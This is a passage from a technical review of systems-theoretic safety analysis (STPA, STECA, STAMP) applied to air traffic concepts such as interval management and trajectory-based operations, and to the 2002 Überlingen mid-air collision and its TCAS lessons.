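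## STPA of interval management and trajectory-based operations

The in-trail procedure was a finished design when the MIT team analysed it, so STPA could add rules but could hardly change who did what. Analysts have more freedom when they start earlier. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) cites a 1984 defence estimate that 70 to 80% of the decisions affecting safety are made in the concept stage. The reasoning behind the estimate is still sound, since redrawing a diagram costs less than replacing equipment that airlines have already bought. However, analysts at that stage have only a description to work from.

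### Interval management

Interval management keeps a chosen gap between aircraft by adjusting their speeds. Levitt and Weitz's *Towards Defining Required Interval Management Performance* divides it into a ground-based part and a flight-deck part. MIT analysts studied both parts for a version called Interval Management – Spacing. In the ground-based part, software computes a speed and shows it to the air traffic controller, who may pass it on to the crew. In the flight-deck part, the controller clears a crew to keep a certain spacing behind another aircraft, and onboard equipment computes the speeds the crew flies.

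In both forms of interval management, the air traffic controller instructs the crew, and the crew controls the aircraft. The software advises the controller in the ground-based form and the crew in the other. The ground-based tool is therefore purely advisory, so this analysis is an early test of STPA on such a tool.

Fleming, Placke and Leveson completed the analysis in September 2013. A month later, Harkleroad, Vela and Kuchar (2013), in *Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Method and Results*, described and assessed it for the FAA. The MIT team had found 43 unsafe control actions for the ground-based form, including these:

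- The air traffic controller gives no clearance although an aircraft's present path leads to a loss of separation.
- The air traffic controller issues an advised speed that creates a conflict.
- The air traffic controller gives the speed to the wrong aircraft.
- The air traffic controller gives a clearance that used to be safe, but only after the same aircraft or another has carried out a different one.

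Advisory software makes the last of these more likely because it computes speeds from slightly old traffic data. The system's documentation indicated that the software might not always receive changes to flight plans, headings and other clearances. If the air traffic controller had turned an aircraft off its route to avoid traffic, the software could keep computing speeds for the path the aircraft had left.

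The MIT team proposed either feeding current flight plans and clearances to the software or training air traffic controllers to recognise and reject bad advice. Harkleroad and colleagues prefer the first remedy, following a US Department of Defense standard that ranks designing out a hazard as the best protection and training among the weakest. The analysis itself gives another reason to doubt the training. It lists two false beliefs that a controller might form: that the software has checked every advised speed for conflicts, and that no advisory means no change of speed is needed. Such beliefs can grow over months of good advice, so a controller who is supposed to catch a bad speed may no longer look for one.

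Several requirements put separation ahead of spacing. The air traffic controller must deal with an immediate conflict before any demand further downstream, and must issue a clearance to resolve it even if the software cannot calculate a valid speed. Conflict alerts should also stand out more on the display than speed advisories. Another requirement is that controllers take "appropriate action" when an advisory is unsafe. This is too vague to help because it does not specify how anyone would know that the advisory is unsafe.

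The clearest finding for flight-deck interval management is that spacing clearances issued by different facilities can conflict when streams merge. Suppose one air traffic control facility clears aircraft B to follow A by 90 seconds, and another clears D to follow C by 90 seconds. At a ground speed of 300 knots, each pair is 7.5 miles apart. If A reaches the merging point at 12:00:00 and C at 12:00:45, the four aircraft arrive 45 seconds, or 3.75 miles, apart. This is below the usual en-route minimum of 5 miles, even though both clearances were safe when issued and both sets of equipment are holding the spacing perfectly. The MIT team suggested showing active spacing clearances to neighbouring facilities, or having software check them against each other.

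### The review for the FAA

Harkleroad and colleagues worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, separately from Leveson's group. They made many criticisms, even though their laboratory had recommended trying STPA on an early NextGen concept, had helped to manage the study and had a contract with the analysts.

They valued the control structure most because it directs attention to every component and every flow of information that could affect safety. It also needs no performance data, so analysts can use it before there is anything to simulate. They judged that trained analysts could repeat the early steps, from drawing the structure to listing unsafe control actions, and get much the same results. They based this judgment on watching one team, and no second team had analyzed the same system.

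The reviewers thought the method failed in the last step, where analysts turn scenarios into requirements. One requirement set the accuracy of ADS-B positions at 0.1/0.3 nautical miles, and the reviewers could not tell where the figures came from or whether the tool needed them. Another came from existing TCAS documents. Others prohibited the new messages from interfering with other communications, although the analysis contained no detailed model of a communication system. All of these requirements came from the analysts' general knowledge rather than the method, though they may be sensible. The reviewers concluded that people with the same STPA training would not always write the same requirements.

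The analysis also produced between 270 and 540 requirements for the ground-based form, because each of its nine high-level constraints expanded into 30 to 60. Some were duplicates, because different unsafe control actions can share a remedy. STPA gave no way to rank the requirements, and no direct way to separate dangers that the new tool introduces from those that air traffic control already has. The FAA needs that distinction when it decides whether to approve a change. The method also had no step for finding requirements that contradict each other, a gap that affected the in-trail analysis too.

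The reviewers noticed at least one scenario that the analysts had missed. The new speed advisories, or the symbols marking old ones, could cover other information on the air traffic controller's screen. The analysis included only a general requirement that the tool must not interfere with existing systems. The in-trail analysis similarly missed the conflict probe at Oakland. Both omissions involved interactions between a new procedure and software that the controller was already using. Air traffic control specialists might have seen the problem sooner, but the MIT analysts were experts in STPA and had only occasional access to such specialists.

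Harkleroad and colleagues listed further questions for later work, including what happens if the software suddenly stops, how the tool changes workload, and whether aircraft using the ground-based and flight-deck forms can safely share an arrival stream. It is surprising that the first question was still open, because an analyst using an older, failure-based method would examine sudden loss of the tool first.

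Their advice to the FAA was to use STPA as an additional tool for early concepts, but not to replace existing methods with it. The FAA's safety process requires estimates of probability, which STPA does not produce. Before any complete adoption, they wanted:

- better software support and a standard way of numbering results;
- a standard procedure for deriving requirements;
- a means of tracking requirements that overlap, conflict or arise from a change to the system;
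- agreed training for analysts;
- tests of system behaviour with and without the constraints that STPA produces.

The recommendation is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The reviewers wrote that only direct comparison with current methods could establish STPA's value, and they knew of no comparison in which separate teams had worked without seeing each other's results. They argue that using it anyway carries little risk, because FAA safety panels are already allowed to choose their own methods and an extra list of scenarios does no harm if someone has time to read it. They also suggest that people who report little benefit from STPA may lack the skill to apply it. That may be true of some users, but the same argument could be used to dismiss any negative result.

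The FAA was still assessing the method a decade later, in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024). ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, issued guidance on it the same year (ICAO, 2024).

### Trajectory-based operations

Unlike interval management, which had a defined tool, trajectory-based operations was only a plan for changing how the whole airspace works. Today's air traffic controllers mostly issue clearances one at a time. Under the plan, each aircraft would follow a path through latitude, longitude, altitude and time, eventually from gate to gate. Software would compute these paths, and ground and air would negotiate changes to them. The planners called a negotiation "strategic" if it concerned events more than about 20 minutes ahead, and "tactical" if the events were sooner.

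In their 2013 paper on NextGen procedures, Fleming and colleagues applied STPA to the tactical case and considered three commands that the ground side could give.

| Command | Unsafe if not given | Unsafe if given | Unsafe timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a trajectory | Normally harmless, but the crew may fly it anyway, or delay may leave the aircraft close to a collision | It leads to a loss of separation, differs from the one proposed, or goes to the wrong aircraft | It is out of date, or the weather has changed |
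| Deny a trajectory | The proposed trajectory leads to a loss of separation, or the present one is unsafe and the crew gets no new constraints | The conflict remains unsolved until the last few minutes | The denial comes too late to avoid an imminent collision |
| Command an exceptional trajectory or heading | The aircraft keeps to its normal trajectory in an emergency | The path leads to a collision, the aircraft cannot fly it, it contradicts a TCAS instruction, or there is no emergency and the crew is overloaded | It comes too late or out of sequence with warnings on board |

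The row on denial differs from the in-trail analysis, where the same research group found nothing unsafe about refusing a request because the aircraft stays where it is. In a trajectory negotiation, the crew may be asking for a new path because the old one has become dangerous, and then a refusal uses up time. An analyst who reused the earlier answer would have missed this.

The table depends on a control structure that Fleming and colleagues described only as possible. The planners had not yet decided who would command whom at each time horizon, so the analysts had to devise part of the system themselves. They note that each design would yield different results.

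### Turning a written concept into a control model

Fleming and Leveson tried to solve this problem in 2015 with a method called Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA). Fleming's doctoral thesis of the same year sets out its mathematical foundations. In their 2013 paper, they had recommended STPA for every phase of development, but in the 2015 paper they described it as more useful once a design has some detail. Harkleroad and colleagues had judged it most useful early on. How useful STPA is at that stage depends on what is available, since it needs a control structure and a new concept is often described only in prose.

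The prose is a concept of operations, a document that describes how people will use a future system. Like STPA, the new method begins with losses, hazards and safety constraints. The analyst then goes through the document and asks four things about each passage:

1. What is the main source of action?
2. Is it a controlling element, an actuator (which carries out commands), a controlled process, or a sensor?
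3. What does it do in that role? A sensor, for example, might pass on continuous measurements, give a simple yes or no, or combine several measurements.
4. What justifies this reading of the text?

The answers give small control loops, which the analyst joins into one structure. The last question matters because its answer provides a record that a critic can check against the document.

The analyst next checks the control structure for three kinds of problem. A safety constraint may have no one responsible for it, or someone may have a goal that conflicts with it. A control loop may be incomplete, for example because a controlling element gets no feedback about what it controls. Two controlling elements may also send inconsistent commands to the same aircraft, or have different process models of it.

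### Keeping to the path and keeping apart

Fleming and Leveson's main example starts from a passage on conformance, meaning how closely an aircraft follows its agreed trajectory. Under the concept, the aircraft and the ground both monitor conformance. The onboard monitor compares the aircraft's actual lateral position with its intended one, takes progress along the route from the flight management computer and height from the altimeter, and checks time.

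The two conformance monitors, one in the air and one on the ground, act as sensors, so the analyst draws two control loops. In the airborne loop, the crew is the controlling element and the aircraft is the controlled process. The crew's process model contains position, height and time, and feedback from the monitor keeps that model up to date.

The analyst then checks who is responsible for each constraint. Air traffic controllers are responsible for separation, but the concept also makes them responsible for conformance. These goals conflict if a single action could achieve conformance but cause a loss of separation.

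An example of such an action is easy to construct. Suppose aircraft A should cross a point at 12:00 and aircraft B should cross it at 12:02, at the same level and at right angles. Both fly at 480 knots. A is running two minutes late and B two minutes early, so B will cross first, with A two minutes behind, and they will never be closer than about 11 nautical miles. A conformance alert draws the air traffic controller's attention to A, and the controller tells the crew to speed up. If A gets back on time while B stays early, both reach the point at 12:00, so the instruction that returns A to its agreed trajectory also creates the danger.

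Fleming and Leveson derive a chain of constraints from this conflict of goals:

- The air traffic controller should not try to return aircraft to their trajectories if those trajectories conflict and new ones will not be ready in time. The paper leaves the limit, in seconds or miles, to be determined.
- Separation takes precedence over conformance in every procedure, algorithm and display.
- The air traffic controller, the crew or both must receive information about a loss of separation.
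- If a conformance alert and a separation alert occur together, the separation alert must be more prominent.

Working air traffic controllers already know that separation comes first. The analysis is useful because it applies that principle to the algorithm and the display, where a programmer who had read only the chapter on conformance could well give the two alerts equal weight. The interval management analysis had reached almost the same rule about displays, but Fleming and Leveson worked on both analyses, so the agreement is weak evidence that other analysts would reach it too.

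A second example changes the control structure. Under the concept, air traffic controllers could negotiate a trajectory directly with a crew, and also with the airline's operations centre, which could pass an approved trajectory to the same crew. The crew could then receive two different trajectories that both appear approved. Fleming and Leveson propose that the airline stop negotiating with air traffic control once a flight is active, or from some number of minutes around departure. Their alternative is to require that the two channels to the crew never be used at the same time. The first solution is safer, because under the second a crew could still receive one trajectory from the airline and a different one from air traffic control five minutes later, and be unsure which was in force.

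### Comparison with a preliminary hazard analysis

The US planning office had already done a conventional preliminary hazard analysis of trajectory-based operations, in which analysts list hazards, causes, severity and likelihood. In 2013, Fleming and colleagues acknowledged that its list of hardware failures, such as the loss of ADS-B or a data link, was useful. But they objected that designers can do little with entries such as "controller confusion" and "software anomaly", whose listed remedies included training and comprehensive testing.

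The 2015 paper presents one entry from each analysis side by side. In the conventional entry, someone on the ground makes a mistake while entering a trajectory change into the automation. The listed cause is "Human error", and the protections are the crew's acceptance of the change, conformance monitoring, ground tools for separation, a data quality check and TCAS. The STECA entry describes the conflict between conformance and separation, with its causes and requirements.

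STECA's entry is more informative, but it concerns a different event. Someone who mistypes a trajectory may have clear goals, and the requirement to put separation first would not prevent the slip. Fleming and Leveson conclude that their method finds many more types of scenario, but the paper gives no count, and one pair of entries is not enough to establish this. They also had the conventional analysis in front of them, as the in-trail team had DO-312. The pair does show that the analysts differed in how far they pursued a cause. A conventional team could have asked why a person might enter the wrong trajectory, but two words were enough to fill the "cause" cell in its worksheet.

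### Remote towers and drones in Europe

Researchers have published few STPA analyses of SESAR concepts and little detail about the ones they have done. The most relevant analysis covers remote towers, where controllers watch an airport through cameras and other sensors instead of a window. In the "multiple" mode, one controller can handle more than one airport.

Stathis Malakis of the Greek air navigation provider and Tom Kontogiannis of the Technical University of Crete applied STPA to remote towers in multiple mode. Their abstract in EuroSTAMP's *Book of abstracts and presentations* (2024) reports more hazards, and subtler ones, than the SESAR Joint Undertaking had documented, at less cost than traditional methods. It does not list or count the hazards, or give the hours worked. SESAR's assessment, of one remote tower serving two quiet airports, had covered normal and abnormal conditions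 as well as failures. Without both lists of hazards, nobody can tell whether STPA found new ones or described known ones in more detail. Both researchers sat on the scientific committee of the conference, which exists to promote the method.

Malakis proposed a similar exercise to the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA). Members of its remote tower group would supply the hazards (IFATCA, 2024), which would bring in the working knowledge that the interval management analysts lacked. Remote tower safety became a more pressing question in November 2025, when two pilots' associations warned that rules and industry practice had not kept up with remote towers. They were particularly concerned about several airports sharing one centre (African Pilot, *Remote Towers Raise Fresh Safety Concerns*, 2025).

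A Czech group, whose abstract is in the same EuroSTAMP volume, applied STPA to air traffic procedures for U-space, Europe's framework of services for drone traffic. Its published findings cover risk scoring, not the hazards of U-space. The group's scoring scheme gave the lowest mark to protections that rely on air traffic controllers, because they depend on training and procedures. Some practitioners thought the resulting risk scores were too high. The group proposes that a trained controller can sometimes count as risk reduction "through design", the highest of the three marks it discusses. That would bring the scores closer to practitioners' opinions, but it would also hide the weakness that the ranking is meant to show, since reclassifying controllers would not make those who have come to trust a speed advisory any more likely to catch a bad one.

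### Evidence before there is a system

Some design-stage findings can be confirmed before the system is in operation. Anyone can read the concept for trajectory-based operations and check whether it gives air traffic controllers two goals without ranking them, or lets two organisations send trajectories to one crew. But reading the concept cannot confirm that controllers will come to rely too much on speed advisories, or that a proposed display will prevent this, because these claims predict behaviour.

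Later operation may not show whether such predictions were right either. If designers remove a danger that an analysis revealed, the accident never happens, and the record looks the same as if the danger had never existed. The concept may also change so much before it enters service that the original scenarios no longer apply. When it changes, analysts can use STPA's numbered links from hazards to requirements to find the affected entries without redoing the whole analysis.

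Expert review is the usual substitute. Floris Goerlandt and Valtteri Laine, who study autonomous ships, note in the EuroSTAMP collection that the validity of STPA analyses has received little explicit attention. They are developing guide questions that a review team can use to test each step, from the purpose of the analysis to its loss scenarios. STPA users found most of the tests reasonable, but Goerlandt and Laine have not yet tested whether the questions improve an analysis.

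A blind comparison would be stronger. Harkleroad and colleagues wanted two teams to analyse the same concept from the same documents without contact, and then to see where the results overlapped. An official working group was preparing its own hazard analysis of interval management, which offered a chance to do this. But the MIT team had already sent the group its results for comment, so any agreement might have arisen because the group had read them.

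That leaves simulation, which the reviewers also recommended. If separation were lost once in 200 simulated sessions, experimenters would need about 9,400 sessions with a new constraint and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that it had halved the rate. STPA scenarios describe the circumstances in which control becomes unsafe, so experimenters can stage those circumstances instead of waiting for them to arise. They could make one aircraft late and another early, trigger the conformance and separation alerts together, and record which one the air traffic controller deals with first under each display. A few dozen sessions might be enough to tell whether the more prominent alert helps. They wouldn't show how often the two alerts would coincide in real traffic, which depends partly on the accuracy of trajectory predictors that the designers may not yet have chosen.

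## Accident analysis of the 2002 Überlingen collision

Fleming and Leveson warned that a crew might receive two different trajectories that both appeared to be approved. The crew of a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona had already faced a similar problem on 1 July 2002, when an air traffic controller told them to descend and TCAS commanded a climb. They descended, but the crew of a Boeing 757 freighter was also descending, as its own TCAS had commanded, and the two aircraft collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, 69 in the Tupolev and two in the freighter.

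The German BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the collision from both aircraft's recorders, the radio and radar recordings, the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer, and four interviews with the air traffic controller. These sources give unusually good evidence of what each person knew and when, which is what a STAMP analysis needs.

### One air traffic controller at two workstations

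The control centre in Zurich was responsible for this part of German airspace. Two air traffic controllers were on night duty, but at about 21:15 UTC one went to rest in a lounge beyond calling distance. Night staff had done this for years, and managers knew about it and tolerated it. The remaining controller did the work of the planning and tactical controllers and part of the supervisor's. His only helper was an assistant with no authority to control traffic.

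Technicians were changing the sector boundaries that night and had put the radar display into a fallback mode. This raised the separation minimum from 5 to 7 nautical miles and removed the visual conflict alert. The controller remembered the larger minimum, but he did not know that the alert was missing, and nothing on the screen showed it. The BFU estimates that the alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, almost two minutes before he acted. A separate audible alert still worked and sounded once, 32 seconds before impact, but nobody in the room heard it. It could have helped little by then, because the controller had already told the Tupolev to descend.

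The technicians had also switched off the main telephone lines, and the backup system had a fault. The Zurich controller tried seven times to ring Friedrichshafen airport about a delayed Airbus that was approaching it. A conflict alert went off at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre 128 seconds before the collision, and controllers there tried eleven times to ring Zurich. The rules did not let them warn the two aircraft without first coordinating with Zurich. The main lines were working again 55 seconds before impact, but nobody had told the Zurich controller, and he left four calls unanswered.

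The controller handled the Airbus from a second workstation, which had its own radio frequency and a radar picture at a different scale, and he rolled his chair between the two. Crews on one frequency could not hear those on the other, so they sometimes called him at the same time. Two colleagues who might have helped were in the room to support the technical work, but he did not know why they were there. The BFU thought that one person could normally have handled three aircraft, but that he could not safely do all the tasks he had taken on.

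### The last two minutes

Both aircraft were at flight level 360 on tracks that crossed at right angles. They were closing at about 710 knots, or a nautical mile every five seconds. The times in the table are based on clock times in the BFU report.

| Seconds before impact | On the ground | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 | | Crew notices the Boeing on the TCAS display, 27 miles away | |
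| 103 | Last moment at which a normal descent instruction would have preserved separation | | |
| 62 | | | Copilot hands over control to go to the lavatory |
| 50 | | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Air traffic controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to flight level 350 | | |
| 36 | His message ends | Crew begins to descend; TCAS commands a climb | TCAS commands a descent |
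| 34 | | | Captain disconnects the autopilot and descends |
| 33 | | Copilot points out that TCAS says "climb"; the instructor replies that the air traffic controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | He repeats the instruction | | |
| 25 | | Instructor acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| About 20 | He says the other aircraft is to the Tupolev's right, when it is to the left | | |
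| 13 | He does not hear the Boeing's report | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | | TCAS commands a faster climb; copilot says so again | |
| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's instructor was in command. A second captain was flying under his supervision, and the copilot who twice mentioned the climb command sat behind them with no assigned duties. Thirty seconds before impact, the pilot flying pulled back on the control column. He may have been responding to TCAS, although the BFU thinks he was only moderating the descent. The controller then repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed the column forward again.

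Repeating the instruction was reasonable given the information available in Zurich. The Tupolev crew had not acknowledged the first instruction, apparently because they were busy discussing the contradiction. The air traffic controller thought they might not have heard him, but the crew took his second call as confirmation that he had the situation under control. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved and turned his attention back to the Airbus.

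### How TCAS pairs its commands

TCAS works without ground equipment. Each aircraft's computer interrogates the transponders of others nearby and uses the replies to track their distance, bearing and height. It then calculates the time to the closest point of approach. Above flight level 200, it issues a traffic advisory, which is only a warning, when that time falls below 48 seconds. If the predicted vertical distance is still too small at 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which is a spoken and displayed command to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. (The computer does not fly the aircraft, so even this "command" takes effect only through a pilot.)

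If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew gets the instruction "climb" and the other "descend". The logic is designed to keep the aircraft from crossing each other's level, so it normally sends the higher one up. That night the Boeing was lower by only about 50 feet, so its crew got the instruction to descend.

The air traffic controller made his choice for a different reason. The Tupolev's flight data strip already showed a planned descent to flight level 350 further along its route, so it was natural to bring that descent forward. Both choices were sensible, and they would have matched if the Tupolev had been the slightly lower aircraft.

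According to EUROCONTROL simulations cited by the BFU, the first pair of TCAS commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The BFU also concludes that the air traffic controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. Its figures support this conclusion, because the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below flight level 360 at impact, and the Boeing would have stayed at flight level 360 without a TCAS command. The aircraft would still have lost separation, because they came within 7 miles of each other long before the Tupolev was 1,000 feet lower.

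An early analysis, *Technical Note RVS-Occ-02-02* (2002), concluded that TCAS itself was a causal factor. This is correct in the sense that the collision would not have happened without TCAS, and it is compatible with the finding that TCAS worked as designed. It does not mean that aircraft would be safer without TCAS, since the system exists for occasions when nobody on the ground acts in time.

TCAS can also reverse its commands when a crew does the opposite of what it was told. The version on both aircraft allowed a reversal only under these conditions:

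- The predicted distance at closest approach had to be larger in the new direction, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
- At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first command.
- At least four seconds had to remain.

The designers had set these conditions to keep reversals rare, so that pilots would keep trusting the commands. But the two aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate, and eight seconds before impact they were still less than 100 feet apart in height. The second condition therefore blocked a reversal when the aircraft most needed one.

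### What Zurich could not see

The air traffic controller could have learned of the TCAS commands from an automatic transmission to the ground or from a crew's report. Nobody had activated the automatic transmission. The Tupolev's crew made no report because it was not following TCAS. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the command came, and the exchange between Zurich and the Tupolev then occupied the frequency. He and his copilot reported their descent 23 seconds after the command. They began speaking at the same time, which made the first part of the report unintelligible, and a call from the Airbus on the other frequency drowned out the rest.

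The controller was left with only the radar picture, which updated every 12 seconds. The update 20 seconds before impact showed the Boeing at flight level 359, within the normal tolerance for an aircraft flying level at 360. The next update came eight seconds before impact. The BFU notes that by then he could hardly have worked out an instruction that would help.

ICAO's procedures prohibited air traffic controllers from trying to change the flight path of an aircraft in a TCAS manoeuvre until the pilot reported that the manoeuvre was over. But this duty began only when a pilot reported the manoeuvre. The rule therefore depended on a working feedback channel, which was blocked for most of the last half-minute before the collision.

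### The accident as a control problem

Wong's MIT thesis, *A STAMP model of the Überlingen aircraft collision accident* (2004), which Leveson supervised, concentrates on the air traffic controller and the Zurich control room. Wong first examines each component's role and safety problems, then how the components interacted and how communication failed as a result. Finally, Wong uses a system dynamics model to represent how conditions in the control room influenced one another and changed over time. Wong's purpose fits Leveson's general aim for accident models in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, which is to go beyond assigning blame and include social and organisational factors. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson applies STAMP to a friendly fire accident, starting with the immediate events and the people closest to them and working up through the levels of command.

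The BFU's facts can be analysed in the same way. In the most important part of the control structure, the Tupolev's crew receives commands from both the air traffic controller and TCAS, which have no direct connection to each other. The TCAS computers on the two aircraft exchange data, but the controller in Zurich learns of their commands only if a crew reports them by radio. The controller and TCAS each had a process model that fitted the information they had.

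| Controlling element | Likely process model | What was wrong with it | What could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller | The Boeing is staying at flight level 360, so the Tupolev's descent solves the conflict | The Boeing was descending too | An earlier report from the crew, or the TCAS commands on his screen |
| Tupolev's instructor | The air traffic controller sees the whole situation | He did not know about either TCAS command | Knowing that TCAS had probably told the other crew to descend |
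| Boeing's captain | The other aircraft will climb or stay level | It was descending | The instructions to the Tupolev, which were on his own frequency |
| TCAS on each aircraft | The crew will start to comply within five seconds | The Tupolev's crew did the opposite | Logic that reacts sooner to a crew doing the opposite |

The entry for the Boeing's captain is an inference from what he did. His crew could hear the radio exchange between Zurich and the Tupolev, so in principle he had evidence that the other aircraft was descending. But he was flying alone, had seconds to act, and had been trained never to manoeuvre against a TCAS command, so more information over the radio would probably not have helped him much.

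Feedback to managers was also poor. Some air traffic controllers avoided the company's internal reporting scheme because they suspected managers would use reports to punish people. The company's safety unit did not know about the technical work planned for that night, so it never assessed the risk.

Management did receive one warning. In May 2001, the same controller had lost separation between two aircraft while working a sector alone. Swiss investigators attributed this partly to an error of judgement and noted that no colleague was there to notice it. The company debriefed him for half an hour and added a range scale to the radar screens, but continued to let controllers work alone at night. The range scale was one of the functions unavailable in fallback mode on the night of the collision.

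### The investigators' causes beside STAMP's

The BFU lists two immediate causes and three systemic ones. The table restates each in STAMP's terms.

| BFU's cause | In STAMP's terms |
|---|---|
| Air traffic control noticed the conflict too late and gave the instruction to descend too late | An unsafe control action in the timing category; the feedback that should have updated his process model was missing, and he did not know it was missing |
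| The Tupolev's crew descended although TCAS told it to climb | Two controlling elements gave one crew opposite commands, and neither knew of the other's |
| The rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory | Regulators, the manufacturer and the airlines had not consistently settled which command had priority |
| Management did not ensure that air traffic controllers staffed every open workstation at night | A safety constraint that no one enforced |
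| Management tolerated the practice of one person working while the other rested | A constraint that eroded over years, despite the warning in 2001 |

The STAMP restatement is most useful in the second row, because the BFU's wording begins with what the crew did wrong, while the STAMP version focuses on what the crew would have needed to know. In the last three rows, STAMP adds hardly anything except vocabulary.

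The human factors chapter of the BFU's report explains why the air traffic controller gave priority to the Airbus, why he saw no reason to call his colleague back, and why the Tupolev's instructor trusted Zurich over TCAS. Wong writes in the abstract that traditional event-chain models tend to focus on human errors instead of the goals and motives behind them, which may be true of such models but is not a fair description of the BFU's investigation. Wong reports recommendations that agree with the BFU's, plus several new ones, so the investigators had reached much of the same result without STAMP.

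STAMP's main contribution is a standard list of questions about the process model and feedback of every controlling element, including managers and machines. Having to ask them makes an analyst less likely to examine only the pilots. Wong's dynamic model also addresses how safety declined over time, which a timeline of the last two minutes cannot show. STAMP depends on an investigation like the BFU's for its facts and, like STPA, does not rank its findings.

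Other methods encourage similar habits. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, began by building a more detailed timeline from the perspective of both crews and the air traffic controller. Researchers have also produced two Why-Because analyses, which link two events by testing whether one would have happened without the other. RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* notes that the two analyses differ somewhat because one analyst relied on information from professional contacts before the final report was published. Whatever the method, an accident analysis can change as more facts become available.

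### A clearer rule for pilots

The Tupolev crew's documents gave mixed guidance. Their flight manual called air traffic control's instructions, together with looking out of the window, the most important protection against collision, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS command. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that TCAS ranked lower. ICAO's procedures let pilots use their "best judgement", while its warning against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS command was in an annex of mainly technical specifications.

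In October 2002, three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if a controller instructs otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO's procedures now require this. TCAS takes priority because it acts last, has more recent data on the other aircraft's height than the controller, and coordinates with the other aircraft's computer. A crew that follows the controller instead may fly into the path that TCAS has just given the other aircraft.

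The rule determines which command pilots should follow, but they must still apply it within a few seconds. The Tupolev's pilots had taken theoretical TCAS training and had practised on the ground in a cockpit, but never in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had practised in a simulator, but none of their exercises included a TCAS command that contradicted a controller's instruction. The BFU therefore also asked for better training, specifically for simulator or interactive computer exercises in Russia.

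### Reversals that come in time

Before the accident, engineers had developed a change to TCAS's reversal logic, called CP 112. EUROCONTROL simulated the collision with this change and found that TCAS would have reversed its first commands. The Boeing's crew would have had to climb, while the Tupolev's crew could have continued the descent it had begun. According to the BFU, this would have given enough vertical separation if the Boeing's crew had responded properly.

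TCAS II version 7.1, which the European Union has required on large aircraft since December 2015, includes a later form of the change. The revision makes the computer better at detecting when its assumption about a crew is false, but it still depends on the other crew's willingness to reverse a manoeuvre they have just started.

### Showing TCAS commands on the ground

The BFU also recommended that ICAO start developing a way to send resolution advisories automatically to air traffic control. If the advisories at Überlingen had arrived with the radar picture, they could have appeared at the update 32 seconds before impact, three seconds before the controller repeated his instruction to descend. He might then have kept silent or told the Tupolev's crew to follow TCAS.

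Three seconds is very little time to notice a new symbol, understand it and change a plan. A faster data link would help, but the display would still show what TCAS has told a crew to do, which may differ from what the crew is doing. For the Tupolev, it would have shown "climb" while the aircraft descended. Someone who trusted the symbol could have replaced one false belief with another.

It is also unclear what an air traffic controller should do with the information. Under ICAO's procedures at the time, the controller was no longer responsible for separating an aircraft once it left its clearance to follow TCAS. If a symbol appears but the crew has reported nothing and may not be complying, the controller cannot tell who is responsible. The display might also tempt controllers to intervene when they should leave the crew alone. Designers could limit this by showing the TCAS command together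 with the aircraft's actual vertical movement, and by blocking only instructions that contradict the command. They would then have to test whether controllers under pressure read the display correctly.

Several of the BFU's recommendations for Zurich were simpler. It wanted at least two controllers on active duty at all times, a warning at the workstation whenever the conflict alert was unavailable, and an audible alert that continued until someone acknowledged it. It also wanted calls to switch automatically to the backup telephones when the main lines were down. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

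### What carries over, and how far

Any second source of instructions can create the same problem if it reaches the same person, uses different criteria and has no information about the first source's instructions. The second source could be another control centre, an airline's operations room or a machine-learning tool that advises the air traffic controller. Which source takes priority has to be decided beforehand, because half a minute is too short to negotiate it. People also need to practise handling conflicting instructions, because they get no experience of this during long periods when the sources agree or only one is giving instructions.

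TCAS should have priority because it coordinates with the other aircraft and intervenes at the last moment, so the rule does not automatically extend to other tools. Those reasons do not apply to a tool that suggests a reroute 20 minutes ahead, when there is still time to question a wrong suggestion. For each pair of sources, an analyst has to work out which has the better information and whether that changes as the conflict gets closer.

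A single accident cannot show how often two sources conflict, or how often crews resolve the conflict safely. Überlingen is well known because the aircraft collided, but if the Tupolev had descended slightly faster or the Boeing slightly slower, the same control structure and nearly the same process models would have led to a near miss. A single accident also cannot show how much each remedy reduces risk. Restoring the visual alert, the telephones or the second air traffic controller would probably have prevented this collision, so the case gives no basis for ranking these remedies.

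Hindsight makes the important connections in a control structure easy to identify. Before the accident, the link between TCAS and the ground was one of many that a designer could have worried about, but someone drawing the control structure in 2004 already knew that it belonged in the diagram.

Überlingen is also hard to use as evidence for STPA because people had already identified both of the main technical weaknesses without it. A 1998 leaflet from the Joint Aviation Authorities, an association of European regulators, told pilots to follow TCAS if its command conflicted with an air traffic controller's instruction, but the leaflet had no legal force for either aircraft. The improved reversal logic also existed but was not yet in service. Supporters of STAMP can fairly reply that it treats weak enforcement as a cause, and so leads analysts to examine why a known rule never reached the crew.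 But the accident does not show that analysts using STPA would have found a danger that others had missed, which can only be tested with analysts who do not already know the outcome.

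## Independent tests of STPA

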